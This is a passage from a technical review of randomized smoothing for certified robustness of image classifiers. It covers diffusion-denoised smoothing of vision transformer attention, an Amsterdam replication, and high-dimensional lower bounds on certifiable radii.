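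The experiments did not reveal the problem. On VOC2007 photographs, the theoretical lower bounds on overlap were 0.67, 0.51 and 0.27 for attacks of size 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and the measured overlaps were 0.67, 0.66 and 0.63. In the main comparison, the attack was designed against the unsmoothed heat map and then transferred to the smoothed one, which makes it a weak test of a worst-case guarantee. The method's overlap was about 10% better than the earlier Sparsified SmoothGrad's, or about 12% according to the abstract of a later version of *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*.

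### Denoised Diffusion Smoothing

Hu and colleagues return to Gaussian noise but clean each noisy image before the transformer processes it. They use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise in small steps, as others had already done for classifiers. At step t, such a model expects an image multiplied by √a_t with added noise of variance 1 − a_t, where a_t is a known constant that falls as t rises. Their method, Denoised Diffusion Smoothing (DDS), works as follows:

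1. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the step t at which (1 − a_t)/a_t = σ², and multiply the noisy image by √a_t. Its noise now has the variance that the diffusion model expects.
3. Run the diffusion model from step t back to a clean image.
4. Give this image to the transformer, and record the attention weights and the predicted class.
5. Repeat with fresh noise, average the attention weights and count the votes for each class.

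The transformer needs no change. The denoiser can make the heat maps and votes more accurate, but the guarantee depends only on the noise added in step 1, because denoising is post-processing.

### How much noise is sufficient

The Gaussian divergence αr²/(2σ²) must stay within both the budget γ for the predictions and the divergence Δ needed to change too many of the top k patches. The sufficient noise level of Hu and colleagues is therefore

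$$\sigma^2 \ge \max\left\{\frac{\alpha r^2}{2\Delta},\ \frac{\alpha r^2}{2\gamma}\right\}$$

with

$$\Delta = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\log\Big((2k_0)^{1-1/\alpha}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}w_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha} + \sum_{i\notin S}w_i\Big)$$

This Δ is the smallest possible value of D_α(w‖w′), while Liu and colleagues minimize D_α(w′‖w). Either is valid because Gaussian noise limits the divergence equally in both directions. But the newer formula can certify much less. It gives 0.32σ instead of 0.34σ in the example with 196 patches, and 1.13σ instead of 1.91σ when one patch has 99% of the weight and another has 1%.

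The theorem should be stated for the average attention vector over many noisy draws. It is currently stated for a single noisy copy, whose attention vector can change from one draw to the next even when the image stays the same. The proof works only for the average, by the lottery argument above. The theorem should also assume that the attention weights are non-negative and add up to 1, because the proof needs them to form a probability distribution.

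For ℓ∞ changes, the required variance again grows by a factor of d. Hu and colleagues' theorem includes this factor, but their algorithm divides the certified radius by d instead of √d. The resulting radius is still valid, but on ImageNet it is 388 times smaller than necessary.

Even with the correct factor, the certified ℓ∞ radius is tiny at the paper's default noise level, σ = 8/255. The paper's attacks change pixels by up to 8/255, or eight brightness steps. The last row of the table assumes exact averages.

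| What stays the same | Certified ℓ2 radius | Certified ℓ∞ radius, in brightness steps | Attack radius as a multiple of the certified one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class, with 100,000 unanimous copies | 3.2σ | 0.066 | 120 |
| Class, with a 99–1 vote | 1.9σ | 0.039 | 203 |
| At least 16 of the top 20 patches, in the example above | 0.34σ | 0.007 | 1,150 |

Cohen and colleagues' larger radius is about 3.8σ for a unanimous vote. The attacks used in the experiments are still 102 times that size, so the theory gives no guarantee against them.

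### The lower bounds

To show that no other noise could do much better, Hu and colleagues state that if the attention module is faithful in the ℓ2 ball of radius r, the noise must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|_\infty \ge c\,\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}}\;r$$

for some constant c, provided that α is sufficiently large and the expected noise is sufficiently small. With γ = εα, this is the bound of Zheng and colleagues for the ℓ2 norm.

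The theorem assumes that the attention module's output is stable, but the proof in the appendix assumes that the noisy image x + z is stable, which is a much stronger condition. A stable noisy image implies a stable output by post-processing, but the converse is false. For instance, if all the weight matrices in the attention formula are zero, the module's output and the prediction are constant. The module is then faithful for every radius without any noise, so the lower bound fails for every c > 0.

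A general bound is possible only if the guarantee must hold for every network that could be applied to the noisy image. One such network could return the image unchanged, so the noisy image itself must then be stable. Randomized smoothing normally works in this setting, but the stated bound is false here too, because it grows without limit as α increases.

Noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖₂/b) shows this. As with the Exponential mechanism, moving the input by r gives a divergence of at most r/b at every order, so b = r/γ meets the budget for all α. For an ImageNet picture, the expected largest coordinate of this noise is about 1,800r/γ. This value does not depend on α, while the claimed bound grows past any fixed number as α increases. A small enough r also makes the noise as small as the theorem requires.

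The false growth comes from the choice of δ. By Mironov's conversion, a divergence of at most γ at order α implies differential privacy with parameters γ + log(1/δ)/(α − 1) and δ. If one puts this into the theorem on column averages with a single record, it would give

$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|_\infty \ge c\,\frac{\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}}{\gamma + \log(1/\delta)/(\alpha-1)}$$

for inputs of zeros and ones. The right-hand side is largest at log(1/δ) = γ(α − 1), where it equals (c/2)√(d(α − 1)/γ). But this choice makes δ shrink exponentially as α grows, and the theorem on column averages does not allow δ to be arbitrarily small. The proof also inherits the small cube and the single record that invalidate the original proof of Zheng and colleagues.

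Gaussian noise is still much smaller than this alternative at the orders α that matter in practice. Its expected largest coordinate exceeds the alternative's only when α is above about 2d/γ, which is about 300,000 for an ImageNet image with γ = 1. The largest certified radii in the examples above come from orders below 2.

For the ℓ∞ norm, the main text of Hu and colleagues gives the lower bound as

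$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|_\infty \ge c\,\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{d\,\gamma}}\;r$$

so the bound falls as the image grows. Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of r√(dα/(2γ)), which exceeds this by a factor of order d. The bound would therefore not show that Gaussian noise is nearly optimal even if it were true. The appendix derives a version with d in the numerator, which would match up to logarithmic factors, so the main text probably contains a misprint. The version in the appendix has the same flaws as the ℓ2 proof.

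The variance argument from the previous section gives a valid replacement. For any α ≥ 2, a budget of γ also limits the divergence at order 2. For additive noise that keeps x + z within this budget, the mean variance per pixel must then be at least

$$\frac{r^2}{e^{\gamma}-1}\ \text{ for the ℓ2 norm,}\qquad \frac{d\,r^2}{e^{\gamma}-1}\ \text{ for the ℓ∞ norm}$$

At order 2, Gaussian noise needs variances of r²/γ and dr²/γ. With γ = 1, its standard deviation is 31% above the lower bound in both norms, and the gap closes as γ shrinks. At higher orders α, the lower bound stays the same, but the variance that Gaussian noise needs grows in proportion to α. Near-optimality at order 2 therefore does not extend to the "sufficiently large" α in the original theorems.

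### What the experiments measured

Hu and colleagues tested three kinds of vision transformer with projected gradient descent, an attack that changes the image in small steps to increase the model's error. Each attack took ten steps and changed no pixel by more than 8/255. On ImageNet, the standard vision transformer with DDS had an accuracy of 0.85 under attack, compared with 0.82 for the best of five other heat-map methods.

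This comparison is hard to interpret because computing a heat map from a trained network does not change its predictions, yet the accuracies listed for the five other methods range from 0.78 to 0.82 on the same transformer. Another table in the appendix gives very different results, with the undefended model's accuracy falling from 95.7% to 2.1% at an attack radius of 2/255 and to zero from 4/255 onwards. With DDS, accuracy is 83.0% at 8/255.

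The results in that table are all multiples of 1/47, which suggests a sample of 47 images. The table also includes DiffPure, an earlier defence based on a diffusion model, which scores 80.9% at 8/255. If the sample is 47 images, DDS beats DiffPure by one image. Noise without a denoiser gives zero accuracy at that radius, so the denoiser provides almost all the measured protection, although the certificate does not factor it in.

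Hu and colleagues also tested how tight their certified radius R is. For images the smoothed model classified correctly, they searched for a change that would alter the class and succeeded 23% of the time within 1.5R and 64% within 2R. This suggests that the certified radius for the class is often not much smaller than the true one. The figures must refer to ℓ2 changes, since an ℓ∞ radius divided by d instead of √d would leave 2R far inside the region where the class provably cannot change. They attacked the predicted class, so the results don't show whether the certified radius is tight for the heat map.

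The strength of the noise in these experiments is also uncertain. The diffusion model ran 45 steps for σ = 8/255, but under the noise schedule in the appendix, step 45 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.16, five times as large. If the experiments used that much noise, each certified radius in the table above would be five times as large, but the attack would still be more than 20 times the certified ℓ∞ radius.

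### The Amsterdam replication

Kurek and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam repeated the ImageNet experiments. The original researchers said the public code was outdated but did not provide the newer version, so the team filled in missing details from a demonstration notebook. The team compared heat maps with the outlines of objects in 4,276 pictures under the same attack. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the heat map correctly assigns to the object or the background. Intersection over union is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over object and background.

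| Study | Pixel accuracy without DDS | With DDS | Intersection over union without DDS | With DDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Kurek and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

Both rows are for the standard transformer and the heat-map method that the original study combined with DDS. The replication supports the claim that DDS helps this method. Results for other combinations were mixed. On DeiT, a second transformer, DDS raised the same method's pixel accuracy from 0.68 to 0.79 but lowered the accuracy of raw attention weights from 0.66 to 0.60.

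The replication also found a regularity in the original main results, which cover three transformers, six methods and eight measurements. Nearly every score rises by exactly 0.02 from one heat-map method to the next, or 0.01 for classification accuracy, and by 0.03 when DDS is added. Scores also rise by exactly 0.01 from one transformer to the next. Only two of the 144 scores break the pattern. Kurek and colleagues could not explain it, and their own scores show nothing similar. Independent measurements on different datasets would be very unlikely to produce such even steps, so the original scores are weak evidence for the size of the effect.

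DDS made the segmentation runs 10 to 14 times longer, even with only two noisy copies per image. Hu and colleagues call their method fast because each copy takes about 0.32 seconds, but at that speed the 100,000 copies they mention as an example would take almost nine hours per image. Two copies are far too few for a certificate. Even if ten copies all agree, the lower bound on the winning class's probability at 99.9% confidence is only just above one half, so the certified radius is close to zero.

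Kurek and colleagues checked two of the theorems and could not verify either as stated. The theorem on predictions guarantees that the class stays the same if γ is at most −log W, the threshold from the lemma of Li and colleagues. The replication requires γ to be strictly below the threshold and gives equality as a counterexample. This correction is minor, because the worst outcome at equality is a tie between two classes.

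Their objections to the sufficient noise level concern its presentation more than its substance. The original proof uses the term "utility robustness", which the paper never defines, but the inequality attached to it is the definition's condition on predictions. The proof also describes Δ as the smallest divergence that keeps the top-k overlap. That would be zero, since a map overlaps completely with itself, but the calculation that follows correctly gives the smallest divergence that breaks the overlap.

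The replacement theorem uses the better top-k formula of Liu and colleagues, but it requires σ² to be at most the larger of two thresholds, whereas its proof shows that σ² must exceed both. As printed, the condition would hold even with no noise. The thresholds also leave out γ, so the theorem can guarantee an unchanged class but not the divergence limit in the definition. The replication did not examine the lower bounds, and its background section repeats the claim that Gaussian noise is nearly optimal.

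### Concepts in medical images

*Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (Hu, Lai and colleagues, 2025) applies DDS to a model that explains its diagnosis with named concepts, such as a visible cell nucleus. The model scores each concept and combines the scores with the transformer's other features to choose a class. DDS is meant to keep the k most important concepts stable.

The next table gives the accuracy on four medical datasets, with and without an attack that can change each pixel by up to 10/255.

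| Dataset | No attack, without DDS | No attack, with DDS | Attack, without DDS | Attack, with DDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 99.0% | 99.1% | 95.3% | 97.2% |
| Lung scans (Covid19-CT) | 80.6% | 81.4% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| Blood cells (BloodMNIST) | 96.2% | 97.0% | 87.7% | 92.7% |
| Retinal scans (OCT2017) | 99.1% | 99.5% | 96.3% | 98.5% |

DDS also made the concept scores more stable. Under the same attack, it reduced the average change in the concept vector from 46% to 17% of the vector's length for skin lesions, but only from 39% to 36% for retinal scans.

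The denoiser contributed more than the noise, as it did with the heat maps. In a separate comparison on blood cell images under attack, the model scored 80.6% with neither component, 81.1% with noise alone, 90.2% with the denoiser alone and 92.7% with both. The model with neither component should be the same as the one without DDS in the table above, but that one scored 87.7%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

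The theory carries over less well. The paper reuses the sufficient noise level, but the top-k proof requires a probability distribution, so it does not apply directly to concept scores, which are weighted sums of features and can be negative. Replacing each score with a number based on its rank, as Liu and colleagues do, would fix this. The paper also adds the noise to the transformer's numerical representation of the patches, so the certified radius limits changes to that representation, not to the pixels that the attack alters. The paper contains no lower bound, although its discussion of limitations cites a proof that Gaussian noise is near-optimal.

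## Bounds reached without privacy theory

The Rényi lower bounds apply only to noise that meets a Rényi budget, but a vote can be stable under noise that doesn't. Uniform noise, for example, has infinite Rényi divergence after any shift but still gives valid certificates. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give natural guarantees for general ℓp balls, as Gaussian noise does for ℓ2. In early 2020, three groups found strong limits on such guarantees for p above 2, and a fourth group extended the limits in 2021, all without using differential privacy in their proofs.

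### Large variance in almost every pixel

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_{\infty}$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, study what properties the noise must have for a certificate to hold for every base classifier. They assume that whenever the score gap p₁ − p₂ at an input exceeds δ, the smoothed answer stays the same throughout the ℓp ball of radius r around that input. The noise z can have any distribution that is the same at every input.

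Blum and colleagues measure stability by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Keeping this distance at or below δ is the same as (0, δ)-differential privacy. They first prove that the noisy copies of x and x + v must be within total variation distance δ of each other for every v in the ball.

Suppose they are not. Then copies of x land in some set S with probability a, and copies of x + v land in it with probability b, where a − b > δ. Take a base classifier that votes for class A with probability 1 − b/2 inside S and ½ − b/2 outside it. At x, class A gets ½ + (a − b)/2 of the votes, so the gap is a − b, which is more than δ. At x + v, class A gets half the votes, and this tie breaks the guarantee.

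The second step gives a lower bound on the noise along a single direction. Suppose shifting a random number by L changes its distribution by at most δ in total variation. If we divide the number line into intervals of length L, the increases in probability from one interval to the next add up to at most δ. Since intervals far from zero are nearly empty, no interval can hold more than δ of the probability. The random number must therefore spread over at least 1/δ intervals, and its mean square is at least L²(1 − δ)/(200δ²).

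To combine directions, Blum and colleagues choose at least d/2 perpendicular changes, each of which moves many pixels by the same amount up or down. These changes have ℓp norm r but a much larger Euclidean length, up to r·d^(1/2−1/p). Adding up the squared noise along them gives, for every p ≥ 2,

$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|_2^2 \ \ge\ \frac{r^2\,d^{\,2-2/p}}{800}\cdot\frac{1-\delta}{\delta^2}$$

Averaging over all sign patterns, as in the variance proof for Rényi budgets, improves the 800 to 200 in every dimension.

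Dividing by d gives the mean square noise per pixel, which grows as d^(1−2/p), or in proportion to d for ℓ∞. To show that the noise cannot be concentrated in a few pixels, Blum and colleagues remove the noisiest pixel and apply the theorem to the rest, whose noise must still hide the same changes. They repeat this until only 1% of the pixels remain. Each of the other 99% must therefore have mean square noise at least of order r²d^(1−2/p)(1 − δ)/δ², although for ℓ∞ the constant is 100 times smaller than for the average pixel.

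When δ is small, Gaussian noise comes within a factor of six of the improved bound, because a standard deviation of 0.40·r·d^(1/2−1/p)/δ keeps the total variation at or below δ. Blum and colleagues conclude that the usual ℓ∞ certificate, which divides a Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √d, is almost the best smoothing can achieve.

The bound is much weaker for confident votes. At the ℓ∞ target of 8/255 on an ImageNet picture, with pixels between 0 and 1, the improved bound requires a root-mean-square noise of 1.2 per pixel for a 75–25 vote but only 0.12 for a 99–1 vote. The Gaussian certificate of Cohen and colleagues needs 18 and 5.2 respectively. The factor 1 − δ causes the drop, and an argument based on total variation alone cannot avoid it. Noise that is zero 98% of the time and enormous otherwise has a total variation of about 0.98 after any moderate shift, which satisfies the condition for a 99–1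 vote. Yet it certifies nothing at that vote, because an attacker can flip the vote by changing the answer on the noiseless copies.

The paper's theorem doesn't imply its further claim that noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each pixel must have heavy tails when p is above 2. The theorem only requires the tail to exceed a certain power law at some point, and Gaussian noise with a large enough variance does so. The paper's appendix shows that such Gaussian noise meets the stability condition.

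### Larger copies of the same pictures

To test the dependence on d, Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to 48 by 48 and 64 by 64. They raised the noise in proportion to √d, from σ = 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, and trained a 110-layer residual network at each size. The three curves of certified accuracy against ℓ∞ radius were similar. They take this as support for a certified radius proportional to σ/√d.

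This is weak evidence for the lower bound. An enlarged picture contains no new detail, so averaging nearby pixels should give about the same votes at each size. By definition, the certificate converts equal votes into ℓ∞ radii proportional to σ/√d. The test used only Gaussian noise, so it couldn't show whether another distribution would do better.

A second experiment tested the "almost optimal" method at a small radius. Gaussian smoothing combined with a robust training method called TRADES certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 test pictures at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. An earlier smoothing method certified 60.8%, and the best method without smoothing in the comparison certified 54.0%. With σ = 0.12, a picture is certified at this radius only if at least 99.98% of its noisy copies agree, so there is little room to certify a larger radius at the same noise level.

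### What the vote alone can certify

Large noise does not by itself make a classifier useless, since a network may be able to average it away. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, therefore add a condition on accuracy. Their smoothing scheme gives each input x its own distribution of noisy copies, which can vary with x in any way. They call the scheme useful if it meets two conditions:

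- **Robustness.** If a set of images contains at least ½ + s of the noisy copies of x, it contains at least half the noisy copies of any y within distance r of x.
- **Accuracy.** For any two inputs at least 1 apart in the same norm, some set of images has probabilities under the two distributions that differ by at least t.

Here, a set of images is the region that a base classifier assigns to one class. With two classes, robustness is the same as Blum and colleagues' assumption with δ = 2s. It depends on the base classifier only through the probability of the top class.

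The theorem states that if s/t is below a universal constant, then

$$r \ \le\ K\,\left(\frac{s}{t}\right)^{1/4}\frac{1}{C_2}$$

where K is another universal constant and C₂ is a property of the norm called its cotype constant. C₂ is the smallest number for which any vectors x₁, …, x_n satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_j \pm x_j\Big\| \ \ge\ \frac{1}{C_2}\Big(\sum_j \|x_j\|^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

with the signs chosen at random. In ℓ∞, take a change of 1 in each of the d pixels separately. Whatever the signs, the sum has norm 1, but the right-hand side is √d/C₂, so C₂ must be at least √d. For general p, C₂ is of order d^(1/2−1/p) when p is above 2 and constant when p is between 1 and 2. The radius can therefore be at most of order 1/√d for ℓ∞ and of order 1 for ℓ1 and ℓ2.

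The proof treats the scheme as a map from images to probability distributions:

1. Robustness implies that inputs within r of each other have distributions within total variation 2s. Accuracy implies that inputs at least 1 apart have distributions at least t apart.
2. Total variation is half the area between two densities, and its square root behaves like ordinary distance in a Euclidean space of infinitely many dimensions.
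3. Theorems of Andoni, Krauthgamer and Razenshteyn turn such a map into a linear one, from the original normed space into a space whose cotype constant does not grow with dimension. The map distorts distances by a factor of at most order (s/t)^(1/4)/r.
4. Any linear map of this kind must distort distances by at least order C₂, which gives the bound.

For additive noise with a density q, Fourier analysis gives a more direct proof for ℓ∞. The squared Hellinger distance, which is never more than the total variation, satisfies

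$$H^2(v) = 1-\int\sqrt{q(z)\,q(z-v)}\,dz = \mathbb{E}\left[1-\cos(\omega\cdot v)\right]$$

where ω is a random vector of frequencies whose distribution depends only on q. Draw each coordinate of v uniformly from [−r, r]. The average of cos(ω·v) is then the product of the terms sin(rω_i)/(rω_i), which is close to 1 only if r²(ω₁² + … + ω_d²) is small. A typical ω_i must therefore be well below 1/(r√d), so changing a single typical pixel by as much as r√d hardly alters the distribution. With the constants included, some one-pixel change of size r√d has a total variation of at most 4.1√s. If t is larger than that, accuracy requires r√d < 1.

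So noise that hides a change of r in every pixel must also hide a change of r√d in some single pixel. The theorem rules this out because two images that differ by 1 in one pixel have ℓ∞ distance 1, and accuracy requires the noise to leave them distinguishable. An ImageNet classifier rarely needs to detect that one of 50,176 pixels has changed from black to white, although Yang and colleagues call accuracy a very mild assumption.

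The ℓ1 and ℓ2 results follow almost immediately from the definition. If r were 1 or more, the distributions for two inputs at distance 1 would have to be within total variation 2s of each other and also at least t apart, which is impossible when 2s < t. The limit on r therefore grows in proportion to the distance D at which the task needs to separate inputs. The ℓ2 distance between images that differ everywhere grows with √d as the resolution rises, so the theorem does not rule out larger ℓ2 radii for larger images.

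The published proof also requires s ≤ t/162. Since t is at most 1, it covers only certificates that already work at a vote of 50.6% to 49.4%. Some such restriction is necessary, because a scheme can return the exact image with probability just under s and otherwise add enormous noise. Moving the input any distance then shifts the vote by less than s, while two different images remain distinguishable with t close to s. At a 99–1 vote, where s = 0.49, this scheme meets both conditions at every radius. It is still useless in practice, because a 99% vote would require the enormously noisy copies to agree almost unanimously.

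Yang and colleagues say their result rules out nontrivial certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of order 1/√d when the certificate uses only the top-class probability, but this claim is broader than their theorem. They also point out two ways around the limit. One is to collect more information about the base classifier, as *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) does with a second noise distribution. The other is to make better use of having many classes.

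### Why noise shaped like the ball does not help

The same paper explains why cube-shaped noise is a poor match for the cube-shaped ℓ∞ ball. When noise is spread uniformly over a solid shape, a small shift changes the distribution by the share of volume that leaves the shape, which depends on the area of the shape's shadow in the direction of the shift. Yang and colleagues prove that the best shape of a given volume is a Wulff crystal, a shape physicists have used since 1901 to describe crystals with the least surface energy.

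The crystal is a ball for ℓ2 and a cube for ℓ1. For ℓ∞ it is a complicated polytope that, in high dimensions, is close to a ball but not to a cube. The optimality theorem covers only inputs whose top class barely has a majority, but the experiments with more confident votes are mostly consistent with it. On CIFAR-10, noise with spherical level sets gave better ℓ∞ certificates than noise with cubical ones.

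At an ℓ1 radius of 4, smoothing with uniform noise in a cube certified 25% of ImageNet images and 18% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 14% and 3% for Laplace noise. Yang and colleagues note that the ℓ1 radii are of the same order on both datasets, as their limit predicts, although ImageNet images have 49 times as many coordinates.

### Independent noise

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, bound the certified radius without any accuracy condition. They prove that, for a large class of distributions with independent and identically distributed noise in each coordinate, the largest ℓp radius one can certify falls with the input dimension d as d^(1/p−1/2) when p > 2.

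A classifier that looks only at the sum of all the pixels is enough to prove this rate for symmetric noise with standard deviation σ. The noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√d, but raising every pixel by a moves the sum by da. Suppose the classifier chooses the top class whenever the noise in the sum is below a threshold, set so that this class gets a share p₁. By Chebyshev's inequality, the threshold is at most σ√(d/(2(1 − p₁))). A change that moves the sum by this amount cuts the top class's share to half or less, so no certificate can exceed

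$$r \ \le\ \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2(1-p_1)}}\;d^{\,1/p-1/2}$$

For a 99–1 vote, the bound is 7.07σ·d^(1/p−1/2), about three times what Gaussian noise certifies. Most of that gap comes from Chebyshev's inequality. If the shape of the noise distribution stays fixed as d grows, the sum becomes nearly normal by the central limit theorem, the threshold approaches Φ⁻¹(p₁)σ√d, and the bound approaches the Gaussian certificate. So in high dimensions, independent noise of a fixed shape cannot noticeably improve on Gaussian noise of the same variance for any p ≥ 2. Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for generalized Gaussian noise, up to a constant factor.

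Uniform noise does worse than Gaussian noise. For noise drawn uniformly from the cube [−R, R]^d, Kumar and colleagues show that the certified ℓp radius shrinks as d^(1/p−1), which is 1/d for ℓ∞. An exact calculation of the total variation by Blum and colleagues explains the extra factor of √d. If every pixel rises by r, the original and shifted cubes overlap in a fraction (1 − r/(2R))^d of their volume, so R must grow in proportion to d to keep that fraction constant. At a 99–1 vote, the top class can lose its majority when the overlap falls to 0.51, which gives an ℓ∞ radius of 2.33σ/d, where σ is the standard deviation per pixel. Gaussian noise certifies 2.33σ/√d, which is 388 times larger for an ImageNet image.

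For uniform noise in an ℓ1 ball of fixed radius R, Kumar and colleagues' bound on the certified radius shrinks as 1/d in every ℓp norm. The noise in each pixel shrinks at the same rate, since its standard deviation σ is about √2·R/d. The bound is therefore a constant multiple of σ and does not fall with d when σ is held fixed.

### Symmetric noise and the ℓ2 radius

Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, drop the assumption of independence. Their noise only has to be continuous and symmetric about the origin, so that z and −z are equally likely. Let Ψ(R) be the probability that the noise has Euclidean length below R. At an input where the top class gets a share p₁, the certified ℓ2 radius satisfies

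$$r \ <\ \frac{5}{\sqrt d}\;\Psi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p_1}{1-5\times10^{-7}}\right)$$

The proof chooses a base classifier whose region for the top class is part of a ball of radius R around x. For any direction u, consider the cap of the ball that lies more than 5R/√d beyond the plane through x perpendicular to u. In high dimensions, noise of any given length up to R lands in this cap for less than 5×10⁻⁷ of the possible directions u. The cap's probability, averaged over u, is therefore also below 5×10⁻⁷. For some u it is no higher than this average, and removing that cap leaves a region with probability at least p₁. The proof assigns the top class a part of this region with probability exactly p₁, then moves the input by 5R/√d along u. The noise can now land in the region only if it has no positive component along u. By symmetry this has probability at most one half, so the top class no longer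 has a majority.

The factor 1/√d is consistent with Gaussian smoothing, whose ℓ2 radius does not depend on d for a given σ and vote. Ψ⁻¹ is a length, and the length of Gaussian noise grows as σ√d, so the two factors of √d cancel and leave a bound of about 5σ. The next table compares this bound with the certificate for a 99–1 vote.

| Gaussian noise at a 99–1 vote | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
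| Typical length of the noise | 55σ | 388σ |
| Upper bound on the ℓ2 radius | 5.1σ | 5.0σ |
| Certified ℓ2 radius | 2.33σ | 2.33σ |
| Upper bound if σ = 1/√d | 0.093 | 0.013 |
| Certified radius if σ = 1/√d | 0.042 | 0.006 |

The last two rows fall with d only because σ does. Wu and colleagues plot their bound with σ = 1/√d. This choice keeps the total length of the noise near 1, so the noise in each pixel weakens as the image grows. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same choice and describes the ℓ2 radius of smoothing as shrinking at a rate of 1/√d, but the radius doesn't shrink this way when the noise per pixel is fixed. The paper proposes smoothing two smaller images with m and n coordinates, and describes the resulting rate, 1/√m + 1/√n, as a slower decline. When the two images are equal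 halves, this rate is also proportional to 1/√d. At a fixed σ, the paper's upper bound is about 7.1σ instead of 5σ, whatever the dimension.

The number 5 is convenient and works for almost any vote. If the cut is at height cR/√d, the same proof works whenever Ψ(R)·Φ(c) is at least p₁. For a 99–1 vote on an ImageNet picture with Gaussian noise, this lowers the bound to about 2.35σ, less than 1% above the certificate. The same bound holds for any symmetric noise whose length is as tightly concentrated around σ√d, so such noise cannot certify a noticeably larger ℓ2 radius than Gaussian noise with the same mean square per pixel.

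Wu and colleagues give a second bound, which replaces Ψ⁻¹ with a radius that depends on the individual input. They evaluated it on 100 CIFAR-10 images and report that the gap between certified radii and their upper bounds is small on real data.

For p above 2, they prove a bound of 5·d^(1/p−1)·Ψ⁻¹ for spherically symmetric noise. A small change to the proof extends it to all continuous symmetric noise. Instead of a random direction, choose a random pattern of plus and minus signs, and move every pixel by the same amount. Hoeffding's inequality limits the share of patterns that put the noise more than cR/√d beyond the plane to e^(−c²/2). The change then has ℓp norm cR·d^(1/p−1), so no certificate can reach beyond

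$$r \ \le\ c\,R\,d^{\,1/p-1}, \qquad \text{if } \Psi(R)\left(1-e^{-c^2/2}\right)\ge p_1$$

If the noise has the same concentrated length as above, a 99–1 vote on an ImageNet picture cannot certify an ℓ∞ radius above about 3.06σ/√d. The Gaussian certificate reaches 2.33σ/√d. Certifying a radius of 8/255 therefore requires root-mean-square noise of at least 4.0 per pixel, while Gaussian noise needs 5.2. When votes are confident, this lower bound is much closer to the Gaussian requirement than the bound from total variation is.

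### How the bounds relate

The table puts these results beside the restored Rényi bound. Constants are omitted, and L stands for the typical length of the noise.

| Result | Assumption | Noise family | Measure of stability | Quantity bounded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and colleagues | Every base classifier is stable when the score gap exceeds δ | Any additive noise | Total variation | Least mean square noise in 99% of pixels, p > 2 | r²d^(1−2/p)(1 − δ)/δ² |
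| Yang and colleagues | Stable at a vote of ½ + s, and inputs at distance 1 stay distinguishable | Any, and it may vary with the input | Total variation | Largest radius | min(1, d^(1/p−1/2)) |
| Kumar and colleagues | A given vote | Independent, identically distributed coordinates | Worst base classifier for that vote | Largest ℓp radius, p > 2 | σd^(1/p−1/2), or Rd^(1/p−1) for a uniform cube |
| Wu and colleagues | A given vote | Continuous and symmetric; spherically symmetric for p > 2 | Worst base classifier for that vote | Largest radius | L/√d for ℓ2, Ld^(1/p−1) for p > 2 |
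| Rényi bound | D_MR budget ε | Any mechanism, additive or not | Rényi divergence at every order | Least expected ℓ∞ error, p ≥ 2 | rd^(1/2−1/p)/√ε |

The first row implies the rate in the last one for additive noise with a small budget. By Pinsker's inequality, a D_MR budget of ε limits the total variation to √(ε/2). An appendix by Blum and colleagues bounds the expected length of the noise, and the largest coordinate is at least that length divided by √d. Together these give

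$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|_\infty \ \ge\ \frac{r\,d^{\,1/2-1/p}}{24}\cdot\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}, \qquad \delta=\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

At ε = 0.1, this bound is 3.5 times weaker than the Rényi bound with its best constant. At ε = 1.82, the budget for a 99–1 vote, it is about 60 times weaker, and for ε ≥ 2 it gives no bound at all. The converse is false, because wide uniform noise has a small total variation but an infinite Rényi divergence.

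Blum and colleagues and Yang and colleagues start from the same fact about total variation, but neither theorem implies the other. Blum and colleagues' theorem describes the noise and leaves open whether a classifier could still be accurate under it. Yang and colleagues' theorem limits the radius directly, but only when the votes are close to even and a change to one pixel must remain visible. The sign-pattern version of Wu and colleagues' proof implies Kumar and colleagues' general rate for continuous symmetric noise with finite variance, because Chebyshev's inequality limits L to a multiple of σ√d. This proof does not require independence between pixels, but its constants are worse when only the noise's variance is known.

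*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes Yang and colleagues' result as a generalization of Kumar and colleagues'. Yang and colleagues' result does allow more general noise, but Kumar and colleagues' bound also covers 99–1 votes and does not require inputs to stay distinguishable. The paper also mentions a bound by Hayes, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which it calls loose.

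Yang and colleagues argue that Zheng and colleagues study a non-standard notion of robustness that implies nothing for the original problem. This criticism is right about the lower bound but otherwise goes too far, because a D_MR budget does give a valid certificate. The bounds for a given vote do apply to the original problem, for the noise families they cover.

The Rényi argument works better for mechanisms that do more than add noise. Total variation distances add up along a chain of small steps, and once their sum reaches 1, it no longer limits how much the outputs at the two ends can differ. A Rényi budget still limits the divergence after many steps, so the proof with the wider cube also covers mechanisms whose noise depends on the image.

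## Certificates that avoid the bounds by using more information

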